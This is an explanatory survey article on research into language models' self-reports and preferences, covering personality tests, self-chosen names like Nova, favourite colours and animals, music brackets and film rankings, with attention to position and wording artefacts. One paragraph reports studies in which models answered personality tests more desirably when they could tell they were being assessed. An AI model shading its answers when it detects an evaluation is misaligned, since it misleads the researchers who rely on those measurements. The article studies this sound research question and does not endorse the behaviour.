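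When the models rated statements one at a time, all 45 combinations of model and trait shifted significantly in the desirable direction. Okada and his colleagues then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in each pair concerned different traits, and their desirability differed by at most 0.18 points on a nine-point scale. To take an invented example, a model might have to say whether "I am considerate" or "I am well organised" describes it better, and neither answer would make it look much better than the other. With the pairs, only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The pairs reproduced the assigned personalities somewhat less well than the ratings did, perhaps partly because they gave 30 answers instead of 60.

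These models were told to look good, so the experiment shows that rating scales are easy to inflate but not that ordinary results are inflated. Salecha and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence. PsyPost's *Scientists shocked to find AI's social desirability bias exceeds typical human standards* reports that models in their study gave more desirable answers when they could infer that they were taking a test, and that the effect was stronger in newer and larger models. A personality questionnaire is thus not a neutral prompt, because the respondent can tell from it that somebody is assessing them. The resulting shift in answers is a form of persona leakage.

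Social desirability doesn't explain the whole profile. When models rated single statements in an experiment by Okada and colleagues, telling them to make a good impression raised their extraversion scores along with those for the other desirable traits. But GPT-4o and GPT-5 describe themselves as no more extraverted than people do. People would expect an assistant to be roughly like this: diligent, kind and calm, but not especially outgoing. At least part of the profile therefore probably comes from post-training on that character. The two studies used different questionnaires, so this comparison is loose.

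An accurate self-description should also predict what the model does. *The Personality Illusion* found that self-reported traits did not reliably predict behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its self-reports in the intended direction but had little or no consistent effect on its behaviour. This might be because human traits don't fit language models. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, therefore built a 300-item questionnaire from things that models do and gave it to 25 models. It didn't predict their behaviour either, which makes it more likely that the problem is self-report itself.

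### One paragraph of instructions

A system prompt can also change a self-description. *models differ in identity propensities*, a forum post, describes an experiment that used system prompts to assign identities to 13 models. One prompt described the model as its trained weights, another as the current conversation, and another as a character, meaning a lasting pattern of dispositions. The model then rated its assigned identity and how it would regard switching to each of the others.

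Models usually preferred the identity they had just been given, making it their first choice in 75 to 96 per cent of trials, depending on the identity. But when the prompt said only "You are {name}, an AI assistant", they preferred to switch to another identity 84 per cent of the time. Starting from this bare prompt, 11 of the 13 models gave the character identity their highest rating. Models seem to have a default self-description, but one paragraph was enough to change how much agency most of them preferred to claim.

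Even the default may be a trained answer. The post points out that several developers' written specifications encourage hedged language about the model's nature, such as saying that its dispositions are "usefully described as preferences". A model that chooses that wording in a test may be repeating what its developer taught it about this question, whereas few developers are likely to train an answer about beer.

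### Nova and Sol

Asking a chatbot to choose its own name looks more promising, because developers are unlikely to have specified the answer. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Why do so many AI chatbots call themselves Nova?* put the question to several chatbots: "I think you should name yourself, what would you like to be called?" Its writer had heard on a podcast that ChatGPT often picks Nova, and the free version did so at once, explaining that the name felt curious, bright and a little mysterious. Her ChatGPT Pro account, which had access to her earlier conversations, chose Sol.

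The models were asked the same question but did not receive the same text, because a chat service with memory adds some material from earlier conversations to the new one. A neutral prompt may therefore arrive with months of the user's interests, phrasing and opinions. This strengthens the mirroring objection from the previous section, because the model no longer has to infer who the user is from one sentence. Some of this context probably influenced the Pro account's response, which described illumination as a fitting association "when most of what I do with you is think things through".

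But a model can mention a user's history when explaining its choice of name without having chosen the name because of it. Memory also wasn't the only difference between the two accounts. TechRadar doesn't say which model answered in either one, and paying customers may get a different model. OpenAI also uses Sol as a model name, as in GPT-5.6 Sol, so the name could have come from there if that model was answering or if the system prompt mentioned it.

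The two answers could also differ by chance. The probability that two independent answers from the same distribution disagree is

$$1 - \sum_i p_i^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of name $i$. Suppose that ChatGPT chooses Nova 60 per cent of the time, Sol 20 per cent and Echo 20 per cent, with or without memory. Two conversations would then produce different names 56 per cent of the time. One run per account can illustrate how memory might contaminate a probe, but it can't measure the effect.

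A proper test would use one account and one model, and switch memory on and off between fresh conversations. With 100 conversations in each condition, a fall in Nova's share from 60 to 40 per cent would be nearly three times its standard error. The experimenter would also have to keep the chosen names out of memory, since a stored name could return in the next answer and look like a stable preference. Stored names may explain some of the stories users tell in *Chatgpt 4o chose its own name*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. One user's chatbot now has a surname too and is called Seren Vale, while another's picked its name early in a months-long collaboration.

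Among the other chatbots in the TechRadar test, Grok and Gemini said they were happy with the names they had. They offered alternatives only after the writer insisted. Grok chose Hitch, after *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, and Gemini chose Atlas. Both names are therefore responses to a different prompt, one that rejected the model's first reply. Claude also said that its name was good enough, and added that it would avoid something like "Athena" or "Nova" because such names read like branding. The writer hadn't mentioned Nova, and when she asked about it, Claude listed it with Aria, Athena, Sage and Iris as common names for AI assistants.

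Both ChatGPT and Claude associated Nova with AI, but one adopted the name and the other made fun of it. The association most likely comes from the training text, and the difference in response from post-training. The AI researcher David Dalrymple, who discussed the habit on the podcast, suggested that Nova sounds new, shiny and celestial, and is also the name of an educational television programme. Nova is also one of the voices in OpenAI's speech software. TechRadar's writer adds that people share their chatbots' names online, where later models can learn them. She had interviewed two people whose AI companions were called Nova, one of them on the companion app Replika rather than ChatGPT.

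### Which fictional AI is it most like?

The same writer had also asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok which fictional AI systems they most resembled. According to TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok*, her first, quickly typed question produced a series of assistants, with explanations about interfaces and physical form. She then added a sentence telling the chatbots to ignore both and to consider things like personality, empathy, values and their relationship with humans. The new answers were:

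| Chatbot | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | GERTY (*Moon*) | A Mind (Iain M. Banks's Culture novels) | Data (*Star Trek*) |
| Claude | A Mind | Data | GERTY |
| Gemini | The ship's computer (*Star Trek*) | GERTY | JARVIS (*Iron Man*) |
| Grok | JARVIS | Data | TARS (*Interstellar*) |

The added sentence changed what "most like" meant, so the change in answers isn't surprising. Each set of answers is a reasonable response to the question that produced it, so the second shouldn't be treated as the models' real opinion and the first as a misunderstanding. By mentioning empathy and values, the writer also showed the chatbots which qualities they cared about. All the characters the chatbots chose are broadly on the side of the humans they work with. None of the chatbots chose HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* and probably the best-known AI in film.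 That omission is consistent with a chatbot trying to make a good impression, but also with one accurately describing itself as helpful.

ChatGPT and Claude named the same three characters in a different order. Shared training text or similar post-training could explain the overlap. Grok's reasons were more distinctive. It cited JARVIS's "dry wit" and compared it with its own irreverent humour, which is close to how its maker, xAI, presents Grok. With only one list from each chatbot, we can't tell whether ChatGPT would put GERTY first again.

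### Counting names

*who do llms self identify as* counted the names that 190 models reported when asked questions such as "Who are you?" and "What should I call you?" without a system prompt. Each model was asked eight questions in eight languages, five times each, so a complete set for one model has 320 answers. Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of the names that models choose for themselves.

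In about 8 per cent of answers, the model gave a name other than its own. Some 60 per cent of the models did this at least once, but the median model did it in under 1 per cent of its answers. The mistakes were sometimes very consistent. When the Chinese model Kimi K2 and two of its successors gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95 to 100 per cent of the time. This may happen because a developer trained its model on the output of another company's chatbot, or because the web contains so many chatbot transcripts. A question about a model's name, unlike one about its favourite book, has a correct answer, and developers have good reason to teach it. If a model can still get its name wrong because of its training text, there is no special reason to trust its account of how it behaves under stress.

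Newer models that work through a problem in text before answering seem better at identifying themselves. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that four of these reasoning models gave the right family name in 314 of 320 trials. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which answer without this step, did not seem to recognise clearly what they were.

Some companies that host models add a system prompt without telling the customer, and it may contain a name. The 190-model count checked for this by sending one-word messages such as "hi" and seeing whether the service counted more tokens than the message and its template could account for. An earlier count, *Some models don’t identify with their official name*, left out 25 models because every available host added such a prompt. A study of self-chosen names would need the same check, which is impossible in consumer apps like those TechRadar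 used.

A study of the names models give themselves could borrow the rest of its design from studies of other short answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models to name a tree, a tool and so on, eight times each in fresh conversations. When he required a single word, Picasso was the most common painter, with 59 per cent of answers, but when he dropped that requirement, the most common was Vincent van Gogh. The most common tree was oak either way. A model that must choose a one-word name for itself might likewise give a different answer from one that can write a sentence, an effect separate from mode collapse.

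Some of Nova's appeal may have nothing to do with AI. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had five models choose between pairs of common American first names. They tested 200 pairs in both orders with 50 wordings of the question, for 20,000 comparisons per model. The name more popular among babies born in 2020 won 65 to 75 per cent of the time, and the name with the larger share of vowels won 54 to 66 per cent of the time. Vowels make up half the letters in Nova, Iris and Athena, and three-quarters of those in Aria.

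In the same experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first in 82 per cent of comparisons, far more often than it favoured any kind of name. The order of the names could therefore easily skew a count if the prompt offered the model a list. Blumer and colleagues also found that small changes of wording strengthened or weakened particular preferences, usually for no reason they could see.

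## Favourite colours, animals and musicians: short answers and their artefacts

A favourite colour reveals much less than five favourite books, but it is quick to ask for one in many wordings and easy to compare the answers. In the last week of 2024, an amateur experimenter put 28 wordings of the question, the first five written by OpenAI's o1, to a dozen chat models at a temperature of 0.7 and posted the answers on a forum. Some prompts were plain, such as "What would you say is your favorite color?" One told the model to imagine painting a mural that captured its essence, and a few began with "Choose!!!!".

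All the prompts asked for a hex code, the notation that web pages use for colours. It has six characters, two each for red, green and blue, with each pair giving a value from 0 to 255 in base 16. In #4B0082, which is indigo, red is 75 (4B), green is 0 (00) and blue is 130 (82). Models have seen many of these codes, and having to start with one keeps them from opening with a paragraph about having no preferences. Some still refused, mostly Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, and the experimenter didn't count those replies.

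| Model | Usual answers |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Indigo, otherwise teal or azure, rarely orange |
| Gemini (experimental, December 2024) | Teal and sea green, rarely indigo |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Sea green, dodger blue, indigo |
| Claude 3 Opus | Pure blue |
| Mistral Large | Intense blue |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Sky blue |
| ChatGPT-4o | Indigo or another blue |
| Llama 3.2 90B | Black |

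Shades of blue were the most popular overall, and indigo was the most common single code. But these results don't show how often a model gave each colour, because the experimenter recorded each distinct answer only once per prompt. The experimenter also asked more times when a model kept producing new colours, which gave those models more chances to show variety. Models were tried only on prompts that seemed likely to produce something interesting.

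Small changes in wording sometimes went with large changes in colour. DeepSeek-V3 chose indigo when the prompt ended "Pick hex rgb color. Output single code", and orange-red, twice, when it ended "Output single hex code". It went back to indigo when three exclamation marks were added before the second version. With so few repetitions, this could be chance. Llama 3.2 90B chose black in every wording it received except the one that told it to imagine "some really really nice color", when it gave blue and green. That prompt also used the words "YOUR favorite color", but it began by asking for a nice colour, which may explain the change, since few people would think of black as one.

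The experimenter suspected that a model could interpret "favorite color" in several ways. It might name its own favourite, the colour that suits a question about favourites, or the colour that most people like. It might also match the tone of the prompt, or produce a colour for no apparent reason. Someone looking for a persona wants only the model's own favourite. Matching the tone would be persona leakage, and a model can name the colour that most people like without having any taste of its own.

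In a couple of trials, the experimenter told models to talk like a doomsday supervillain out of H. P. Lovecraft, without suggesting any colours. Most picked black, and some mentioned crimson or an ashen shade, so a newly adopted character can determine the colour a model chooses. Llama 3.2 90B also chose black (#000000) under the other prompts, which were meant to reach the default persona. It called itself an "enigma" and a "digital being" there, so its default may have been a little gloomy. But it may also have chosen #000000 because that is one of the most common colour codes on the web. Asking for a colour's name instead of its code would help to separate these explanations.

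### One person or a crowd

A commenter thought the colours showed mode collapse, since random people would surely like more colours than these models did. The experimenter replied that the prompts had asked for *the* favourite colour, not a random one. In two surveys that the experimenter called dubious, about 30 per cent of people chose blue, 15 per cent purple and 10 per cent green, so the models chose blue only somewhat more often than people did, and red somewhat less often. The commenter wasn't persuaded. Pink and red were rare among the models' answers, white was absent, and the models kept returning to a handful of colours even though hex codes can express 16.8 million.

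The two were using different standards. One person asked the question a hundred times should give the same answer each time, and nobody would call that collapse, but a hundred people should give many answers. We should compare a model with the one person if it plays a single character, and with the hundred people if it draws on everything that people write about colours. These models' answers varied more than one person's should and less than a hundred people's should.

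Mode collapse is easier to recognise when the correct distribution is known. *LLMs have favorites numbers* describes a test in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro had to pick a random number from 0 to 100. Each number should come up about 1 per cent of the time, but the models chose a few, such as 42 and 72, far more often than the rest, and GPT-3.5 Turbo picked 47 especially often. Because the prompt asked for a random number, even a character with a favourite number should have ignored that preference.

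Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for the same concentration in ordinary requests. They collected about 26,000 open-ended questions that people had put to a chatbot, selected 100, and had each model answer each one 50 times at temperature 1. A further program turned every answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers with embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

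$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way and close to 0 when they have nothing to do with each other. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's 50 answers to a question had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models resembled each other almost as much, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair. Two models from the Qwen family even wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models had to write a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

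A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret on its own. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to different questions have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, though they offer this only as a reference for the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same question will exceed that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore compared answers to the same question that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do converge, but by less than the original comparison suggests.

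Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model read the metaphors and label what each one compared time to. In 750 answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used a river, and in 2,150 answers from the original study, 90.2 per cent did. The rest were spread over many images. One way to summarise such a distribution is the effective number of options,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

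where $p_i$ is the share of option $i$. Four equally common options give 4. If one of the four takes 97 per cent and the others 1 per cent each, the effective number is about 1.2. Among the newer models' answers that kept to a single metaphor, it was 1.86.

These results don't show that the models' metaphors are less varied than people's, because neither research group has a usable sample of human metaphors. People too have compared time to a river, since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers from crowd workers but suspected that language models had written most of them.

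We know roughly which colours people like, so we can compare models' choices with theirs. Bajaj had ten models, five American and five Chinese, choose from ten colours in 4,000 trials. They chose blue 67.2 per cent of the time when the options were hex codes and 91.8 per cent when they were colour names. At temperature 0, the effective number of colours fell from about 3.3 with codes to about 1.4 with names, and six of the ten names were never chosen. The forum test used hex codes, so it probably understated the models' preference for blue. Surveys of people differ in the colours they offer, but that can hardly explain the gap between 92 per cent for models and 30 per cent for people.

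Even so, the models may have correctly learned how often people choose each colour. If 30 per cent of people say blue and no other colour is as popular, a model that always gives the most likely answer will say blue every time and appear to have a firm favourite. Models from ten companies would do the same, since blue is the most common choice in all their training text. Blue is therefore poor evidence about a model's character. Llama's answer of black is better evidence, because always giving the most likely answer can't produce it.

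An experimenter might try to avoid mode collapse by rewording the prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings, including one that told the model to avoid whatever metaphor most models would produce and one that began "You are a poet known for startling, unexpected imagery". The strongest rewording reduced the most common idea from 48 per cent of the classifiable answers to about 35, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly. This remedy has a serious drawback for a study of taste, because the poet is a persona and an unusual favourite named after such a line may reflect what startling poets like.

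### Octopuses

The favourites in *AI loves octopuses*, a forum post, are harder to explain by popularity. Its author first asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek for their favourite animal in ordinary chats, and all five said the octopus, even after explaining that AIs have no preferences. The author then asked 22 models from the same companies 113 times each. Three answers made up over 70 per cent of the 2,486 replies. The tiger came fourth with 4.8 per cent, nearly all from Grok 3, and the elephant fifth with 3.5 per cent.

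According to the author, octopuses almost never appear on people's lists of favourite animals. If so, the models can't simply be exaggerating the most common human answer, as they might with blue. Post-training is a more likely source, and the author suggests that training a character to be friendly also makes it like friendly animals, which is close to Assadi's argument about books and beer. The models' preference for dogs over cats supports this, as it was much stronger than in polls of people. But the author admits that on the plain question about a favourite animal, seven models preferred cats and five preferred dogs, though three of the seven did so by a single vote.

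To explain the choice of octopus and dolphin, the author asked the models which traits they associated with each. Among other things, the models described octopuses as loners and dolphins as social, and the author thought the traits mostly matched the character that AI companies try to train. Popular writing often presents the octopus as the nearest thing on Earth to an alien intelligence, so it would also suit an AI interested in unusual minds, like the Claudes that chose *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Under either explanation, the octopus is a better clue to the Assistant's character than blue is. However, it doesn't distinguish one company's Assistant from another's, and later models may have been trained on text about earlier models' love of octopuses.

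The exceptions show that the question can also distinguish some models from others. Grok 3 almost always chose the tiger, while Grok 4 Fast, from the same company, more often chose red pandas and otters. Gemini 2.0 Flash often named red pandas, axolotls and orcas, and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly refused to answer. With 113 answers per model, the margin of error on a share of 50 per cent is about 9 points, so differences as large as those between the two Grok models are not chance. Someone who deliberately altered a model's training could ask the same question before and after to see whether its favourites had changed.

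The author repeated the favourite-animal experiment with "best", "greatest", "most wonderful" and "most likeable", and each adjective changed the models' answers in a different way, although some trends survived. "What is the greatest animal?" also sounds as if it had a correct answer, so the author tried "What animal do you think is the greatest?", and some answers changed again. A shift from octopuses to elephants could therefore come from one adjective, so an experimenter should test several wordings and attribute the shift to training only if it appears under all of them.

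### A knockout for musicians

Tyler Cosgrove suspected that language models have no taste in music and just repeat top-ten lists. In August 2025 he tested this by having each model choose between two artists at a time instead of asking for a list. He shuffled the 5,000 most-played artists on ListenBrainz, which records what its users listen to, and ran a 13-round knockout of 4,999 matches for each model. All the models together cost him about $30, according to TBPN Digest's *Do LLMs have music taste?* (2025), an automated summary of a discussion of the experiment.

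A knockout is a cheap way to find a winner but an unreliable way to measure taste. Suppose that a model picks a certain artist 80 per cent of the time, whoever the opponent is. The artist's chance of surviving 13 rounds is

$$0.8^{13} \approx 0.055,$$

or about 5.5 per cent. To have an even chance, the artist would need to win about 95 per cent of matches. A full bracket of 13 rounds has room for 8,192 artists, so many of the 5,000 must skip a round, but an artist who plays only 12 matches still survives just 6.9 per cent of the time. Most of a model's real favourites will therefore be missing from the end of any one bracket.

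The draw also adds luck. Even a perfectly consistent model will eliminate its second-favourite artist in the first round if that artist is drawn against the favourite, and in about half of all draws the two meet before the final. Running many brackets with fresh draws would help, as would fitting a Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each artist's strength from all their matches.

In the brackets, Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured Miles Davis, John Coltrane, Stevie Wonder and Bach, and GPT-4.1's choices were similarly safe. Claude had also named Miles Davis and Stevie Wonder when it listed its favourites for Assadi. Because these two names appeared in quite different designs, they are less likely to be artefacts of format, although both men are famous enough to do well with almost any model.

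Computers sort symbols and digits before letters, and GPT-5's choices included several musicians whose names would come near the top of a list sorted this way: $uicideboy$, +44, 21 Savage, 2 Chainz, 10,000 Maniacs and A Flock of Seagulls. These choices looked far more adventurous, and a playlist of the artists' best-known songs reportedly felt like the work of somebody with taste. Grok 4 and a reasoning model from DeepSeek also favoured names that sort early, while Gemini's reasoning model and Llama 3 did not.

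The suggested explanation is that these reasoning models couldn't choose between two artists and picked the one that came first alphabetically. This is a guess, because the service Cosgrove used returned only the chosen name, without the reasoning that would have shown such a rule. It would be easy to test with ordinary names, since a model that sorts alphabetically should also pick ABBA over ZZ Top. TBPN Digest suspects that the three companies trained their models in a similar way, but alphabetical order is an obvious enough tie-breaker that they could have arrived at it separately.

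The rule can dominate the results even if a model uses it only some of the time. Suppose the model picks alphabetically in half of its matches and at random in the other half. The artist who comes first alphabetically then wins each match with probability 0.75, and wins all 13 rounds with probability $0.75^{13}$, or about 2.4 per cent. If every choice were random, that probability would be $0.5^{13}$, or about 0.012 per cent. The bias therefore makes this artist nearly 200 times as likely to win the competition, although it changes the result of only one in four of the artist's matches.

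The summary also reports that the models' final selections included no country music apart from Johnny Cash, whom Grok 3 chose, and attributes this to post-training. The bracket can't support that conclusion. The summary doesn't give the number of country artists among the 5,000, and ListenBrainz users may play less country than the public does. If 2 per cent of the 5,000 were country artists, 16 finalists drawn at random would include none about 72 per cent of the time. Several models with no country finalists would be stronger evidence, but results from models that share training text and a tendency to sort names are not independent.

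### When the order decides

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, studied what models do when they have no real preference, using paint colours for a child's room. They sorted the colours into four groups, from "Ideal" to "Harsh", and had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between pairs of similar colours, showing each pair in both orders. At temperature 0, each model chose the same position at least 98 per cent of the time in every group. Showing each pair in only one order would have produced what looked like firm favourites, almost all of them due to the order.

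A model might do this because it has no preference and needs a way to break ties, or because the order overrides a preference it does have. Yin and colleagues tell these cases apart by repeating the question at temperature 1. They show both orders equally often and work out how often the model picks colour *a* over colour *b*:

| Type of preference | Share for *a* at temperature 0 | Share for *a* at temperature 1 |
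|---|---|---|
| Robust | About 100% | Above 50% |
| Fragile | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Indifferent | About 50% | 50% |

They illustrate a fragile preference with invented numbers. Suppose that colour *a* is worth 5 to the model, colour *b* is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gains 0.2. At temperature 0 the first colour always wins, because 5.2 beats 5.1 and 5.3 beats 5. Suppose a higher temperature then adds a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 to the first colour's value. The first colour now wins 62.5 per cent of the time when it is *a* and 87.5 per cent when it is *b*. Over both orders *b* wins 62.5 per cent of choices, so the preference for *b* that was hidden at temperature 0 becomes visible.

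In eight of the twelve combinations of model and colour group, a significant preference appeared at temperature 1 but not at temperature 0. This contradicts the usual advice to set the temperature low for reliable answers. It is also a problem for studies of newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7, which accept only the default temperature and so can't be tested at both settings.

The position that a model favoured also depended on the colours. All three models tended to choose the first of two attractive colours and the second of two unattractive ones. With three plain colours at temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini always chose the middle one. An experimenter therefore can't, for example, measure a model's position bias on pairs of popular films and use it to correct the model's choices between unpopular ones.

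These three models are from 2024, but the problem persists in newer ones. Alonso (2026), in *Arbitrary Choices Are Not Random*, had 42 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between two ordinary words such as "river" and "forest". The prompt gave no reason for choosing and asked for a one-word reply. Each model saw 30 pairs in both orders, with and without a loosely related sentence in front, ten times per condition. This produced 48,316 usable answers at temperature 0.7.

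The two orders make it possible to separate position from words. Let $f_1$ be the share of first-option choices in the original order and $f_2$ the share after swapping. Without the extra sentence, these were 75.8 and 59.3 per cent. The average share for the first position is

$$\frac{f_1 + f_2}{2} = \frac{75.8 + 59.3}{2} \approx 67.5\%,$$

and the average share for the word that originally came first is

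$$\frac{f_1 + (100 - f_2)}{2} = \frac{75.8 + 40.7}{2} \approx 58.2\%.$$

If neither mattered, both figures would be 50 per cent. English idiom may explain part of the word effect, because many of the pairs were originally in their usual order, such as "up" before "down" and "sweet" before "bitter".

The position effect varies widely between models. Across all conditions, Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B chose the first option 82.4 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it 67.1 per cent of the time, whereas GPT-5.4 chose the second option 65.2 per cent of the time. The effect can also depend on which company hosts the model. In a longer article on the audit, Alonso reports that Llama 3.3 70B chose the first option 68.3 per cent of the time on one host and 76.0 per cent on another. Two studies of the same model could therefore find different favourites because they used different hosts.

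Swapping the order removes the position effect but not the preference for particular words. Over both orders, the models chose "sweet" over "bitter" 90.6 per cent of the time, "smooth" over "rough" 88.3 per cent and, in keeping with the colour tests, "blue" over "red" 74.4 per cent. Only "triangle" and "oval" tied exactly. Position had almost no effect on Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which had some of the strongest word preferences. Word frequency alone does not explain the preferences, since the more common word won only 19 of the 30 pairs. "Mellow" beat "sharp" about 70 per cent of the time even though it is much rarer.

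A single sentence could overturn most of these preferences. Putting a sentence about a sunset walk before the choice raised the share for "red" from 25.5 to 99.8 per cent, and a remark that somebody had served coffee without milk raised the share for "bitter" from 10.1 to 99.8 per cent. But a sentence about an almost empty bakery case, which Alonso expected to favour "sweet", lowered its share from 90.3 to 38.3 per cent. A preference can therefore be strong over hundreds of neutral trials and still change in response to a cue that an experimenter might add without thinking.

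It's less clear whether a study of taste should subtract the word effect. If a model prefers blue to red in every order and wording, that regularity is an elicited preference, and subtracting it would remove the result. With musicians, though, the word is only the artist's name, and a model may favour the name without having any view of the music. Blumer and colleagues found that models favoured first names with more vowels, and names that start with a dollar sign may have had an advantage in Cosgrove's bracket. One could test this by adding invented artists to the bracket, some with names like +44 and some with names like Miles Davis. If GPT-5 also advanced the invented bands with numbers in their names to the last rounds, its choices would have very little to do with music.

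## Films: 160,000 forced choices

Cosgrove's knockout eliminated an artist after one loss, so most of the artists a model might like dropped out early. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (Jee and Shaw, 2026), the largest study of taste in this field, also made models choose between two items at a time. But it kept films in the contest after they lost, so Jee and Shaw could rank all 200.

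They wanted to know what a model's taste follows if it comes from the training text. The web contains far more about box-office hits than about obscure masterpieces, so a model that follows the amount of text should prefer the hits. Reviews, lists of great films and course syllabuses make up much less of the web, but they praise different films, and a model that follows praise should prefer those. To separate the two, Jee and Shaw took films from a critics' canon and from box-office records and sorted them into three sets:

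| Set | Examples | Median number of IMDb votes |
|---|---|---|
| Acclaimed hits | *The Godfather*, *Spirited Away* | About 1.2 million |
| Acclaimed only | *Pather Panchali*, *Yojimbo*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire* | 26,431 |
| Successful only | *Cars 2*, *The Angry Birds Movie* | 312,582 |

The votes are ratings by users of the film database IMDb, and Jee and Shaw use the number of votes as a measure of how visible a film is.

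The film experiment covered a larger and a smaller model from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Alibaba. Each prompt gave the titles and release years of two films in random order and required the model to pick the one it preferred. Each model completed five runs of 4,000 comparisons at temperature 0, for a total of 20,000 per model and 160,000 overall.

### From choices to a ranking

In one run, a film takes part in 40 comparisons on average, although it has 199 possible opponents. Its share of wins therefore depends partly on whether it happened to meet *The Godfather* or *Cars 2*. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each film $i$ a strength $\lambda_i$ and assuming that

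$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{\lambda_i}}{e^{\lambda_i} + e^{\lambda_j}}.$$

The odds that one film beats another then depend only on the difference between their strengths, and a win over a strong film counts for more than a win over a weak one.

In an invented example, a model prefers *The Godfather* to *Pather Panchali* in 60 of 100 comparisons (odds of 1.5), and *Pather Panchali* to *Cars 2* in 80 of 100 (odds of 4). Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so *The Godfather* should beat *Cars 2* with odds of 6, or about 86 times in 100. If it wins only 70, no three strengths can reproduce all the results, so the method finds the strengths that make the results as likely as possible. Here they are 1.17 for *The Godfather*, 1.03 for *Pather Panchali* and 0 for *Cars 2*, which predict 54, 74 and 76 wins instead of 60, 80 and 70. Each film's predicted total still matches its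 actual number of wins, but the strengths no longer show that the pairings disagreed.

A ranking of this kind is only useful if the choices are consistent enough to fit on one scale. Jee and Shaw checked this in several ways, including by looking for cycles, in which a model prefers film A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all trios would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible outcomes are circular. The language models produced cycles in 3.8 to 12.7 per cent of trios. Choices simulated from the Bradley–Terry model would have produced them in 16.1 to 19.9 per cent, so the language models were more consistent than the method assumes. The estimated strengths also correctly predicted 69 to 83 per cent of the comparisons that Jee and Shaw had held back from the estimation, depending on the language model.

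The check on repeated questions is much less informative. Jee and Shaw put some comparisons to each model again, 400 calls in all, and the answers agreed at least 95.9 per cent of the time. Answers should agree at temperature 0, however slight the model's leaning. A win rate at that setting counts the pairings in which a film is ahead by any margin, so it can make a slight leaning look like a firm taste. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) review the dispute over using temperature 0 in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, and cite the statistician Miller's warning that lowering the temperature can bias an estimate. In his example of a true-or-false question, going from temperature 1 to 0 moved the expected result from 2/3 to 3/4 and tripled the variance.

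The five runs are more useful than the repeated calls. Each model's rankings from different runs had an average correlation between 0.831 and 0.925, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The lowest figure belongs to Claude Haiku 4.5, which had answered every one of its repeated calls identically. Identical prompts would therefore have produced identical rankings, so the runs must have differed in which films were paired or which title came first, and Haiku's ranking depended on that more than the others' did. This variation is worth measuring. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which going from 1 to 20 repeats of the same question raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365, and a comparison in which changing the order of the options improved the reliability of judgements more than extra repeats at the same cost.

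### Acclaim against popularity

All eight models preferred acclaimed-only films to successful-only ones:

| Company | Larger model | Smaller model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4: 87.8% | GPT-5.4 Nano: 70.3% | 17.5 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 3: 84.1% | Mistral Small 3.2: 77.1% | 7.1 |
| Alibaba | Qwen2.5-Plus: 79.7% | Qwen2.5-Turbo: 66.3% | 13.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 77.7% | Claude Haiku 4.5: 65.6% | 12.1 |

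Acclaimed-only films usually beat successful-only films, even though the median successful-only film has about twelve times as many IMDb votes as the median acclaimed-only one. Acclaimed hits also beat successful-only films, with win rates between 76.6 and 91.4 per cent. These results rule out the simplest explanation of a model's favourites, which is that it names whatever people write about most.

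*Spirited Away*, *The Godfather*, *Portrait of a Lady on Fire*, *Pather Panchali* and *Yojimbo* were the five films that ranked highest across the models. The five lowest were *The Angry Birds Movie*, *Cars 2*, *The Fantastic Four: First Steps*, the Chinese film *Pegasus 2* and *Twenty Years Later*. Every model penalised *Twenty Years Later*, an acclaimed Brazilian documentary from 1984. Its original title is *Cabra Marcado para Morrer*, so a model given only the English title and the year may not have recognised it. *The Fantastic Four: First Steps* may also have ranked low because models didn't know it. It came out in 2025, after Alibaba had released the Qwen2.5 family, and has had little time to enter a critics' canon. The lowest rankings may therefore partly reflect how a title sounds.

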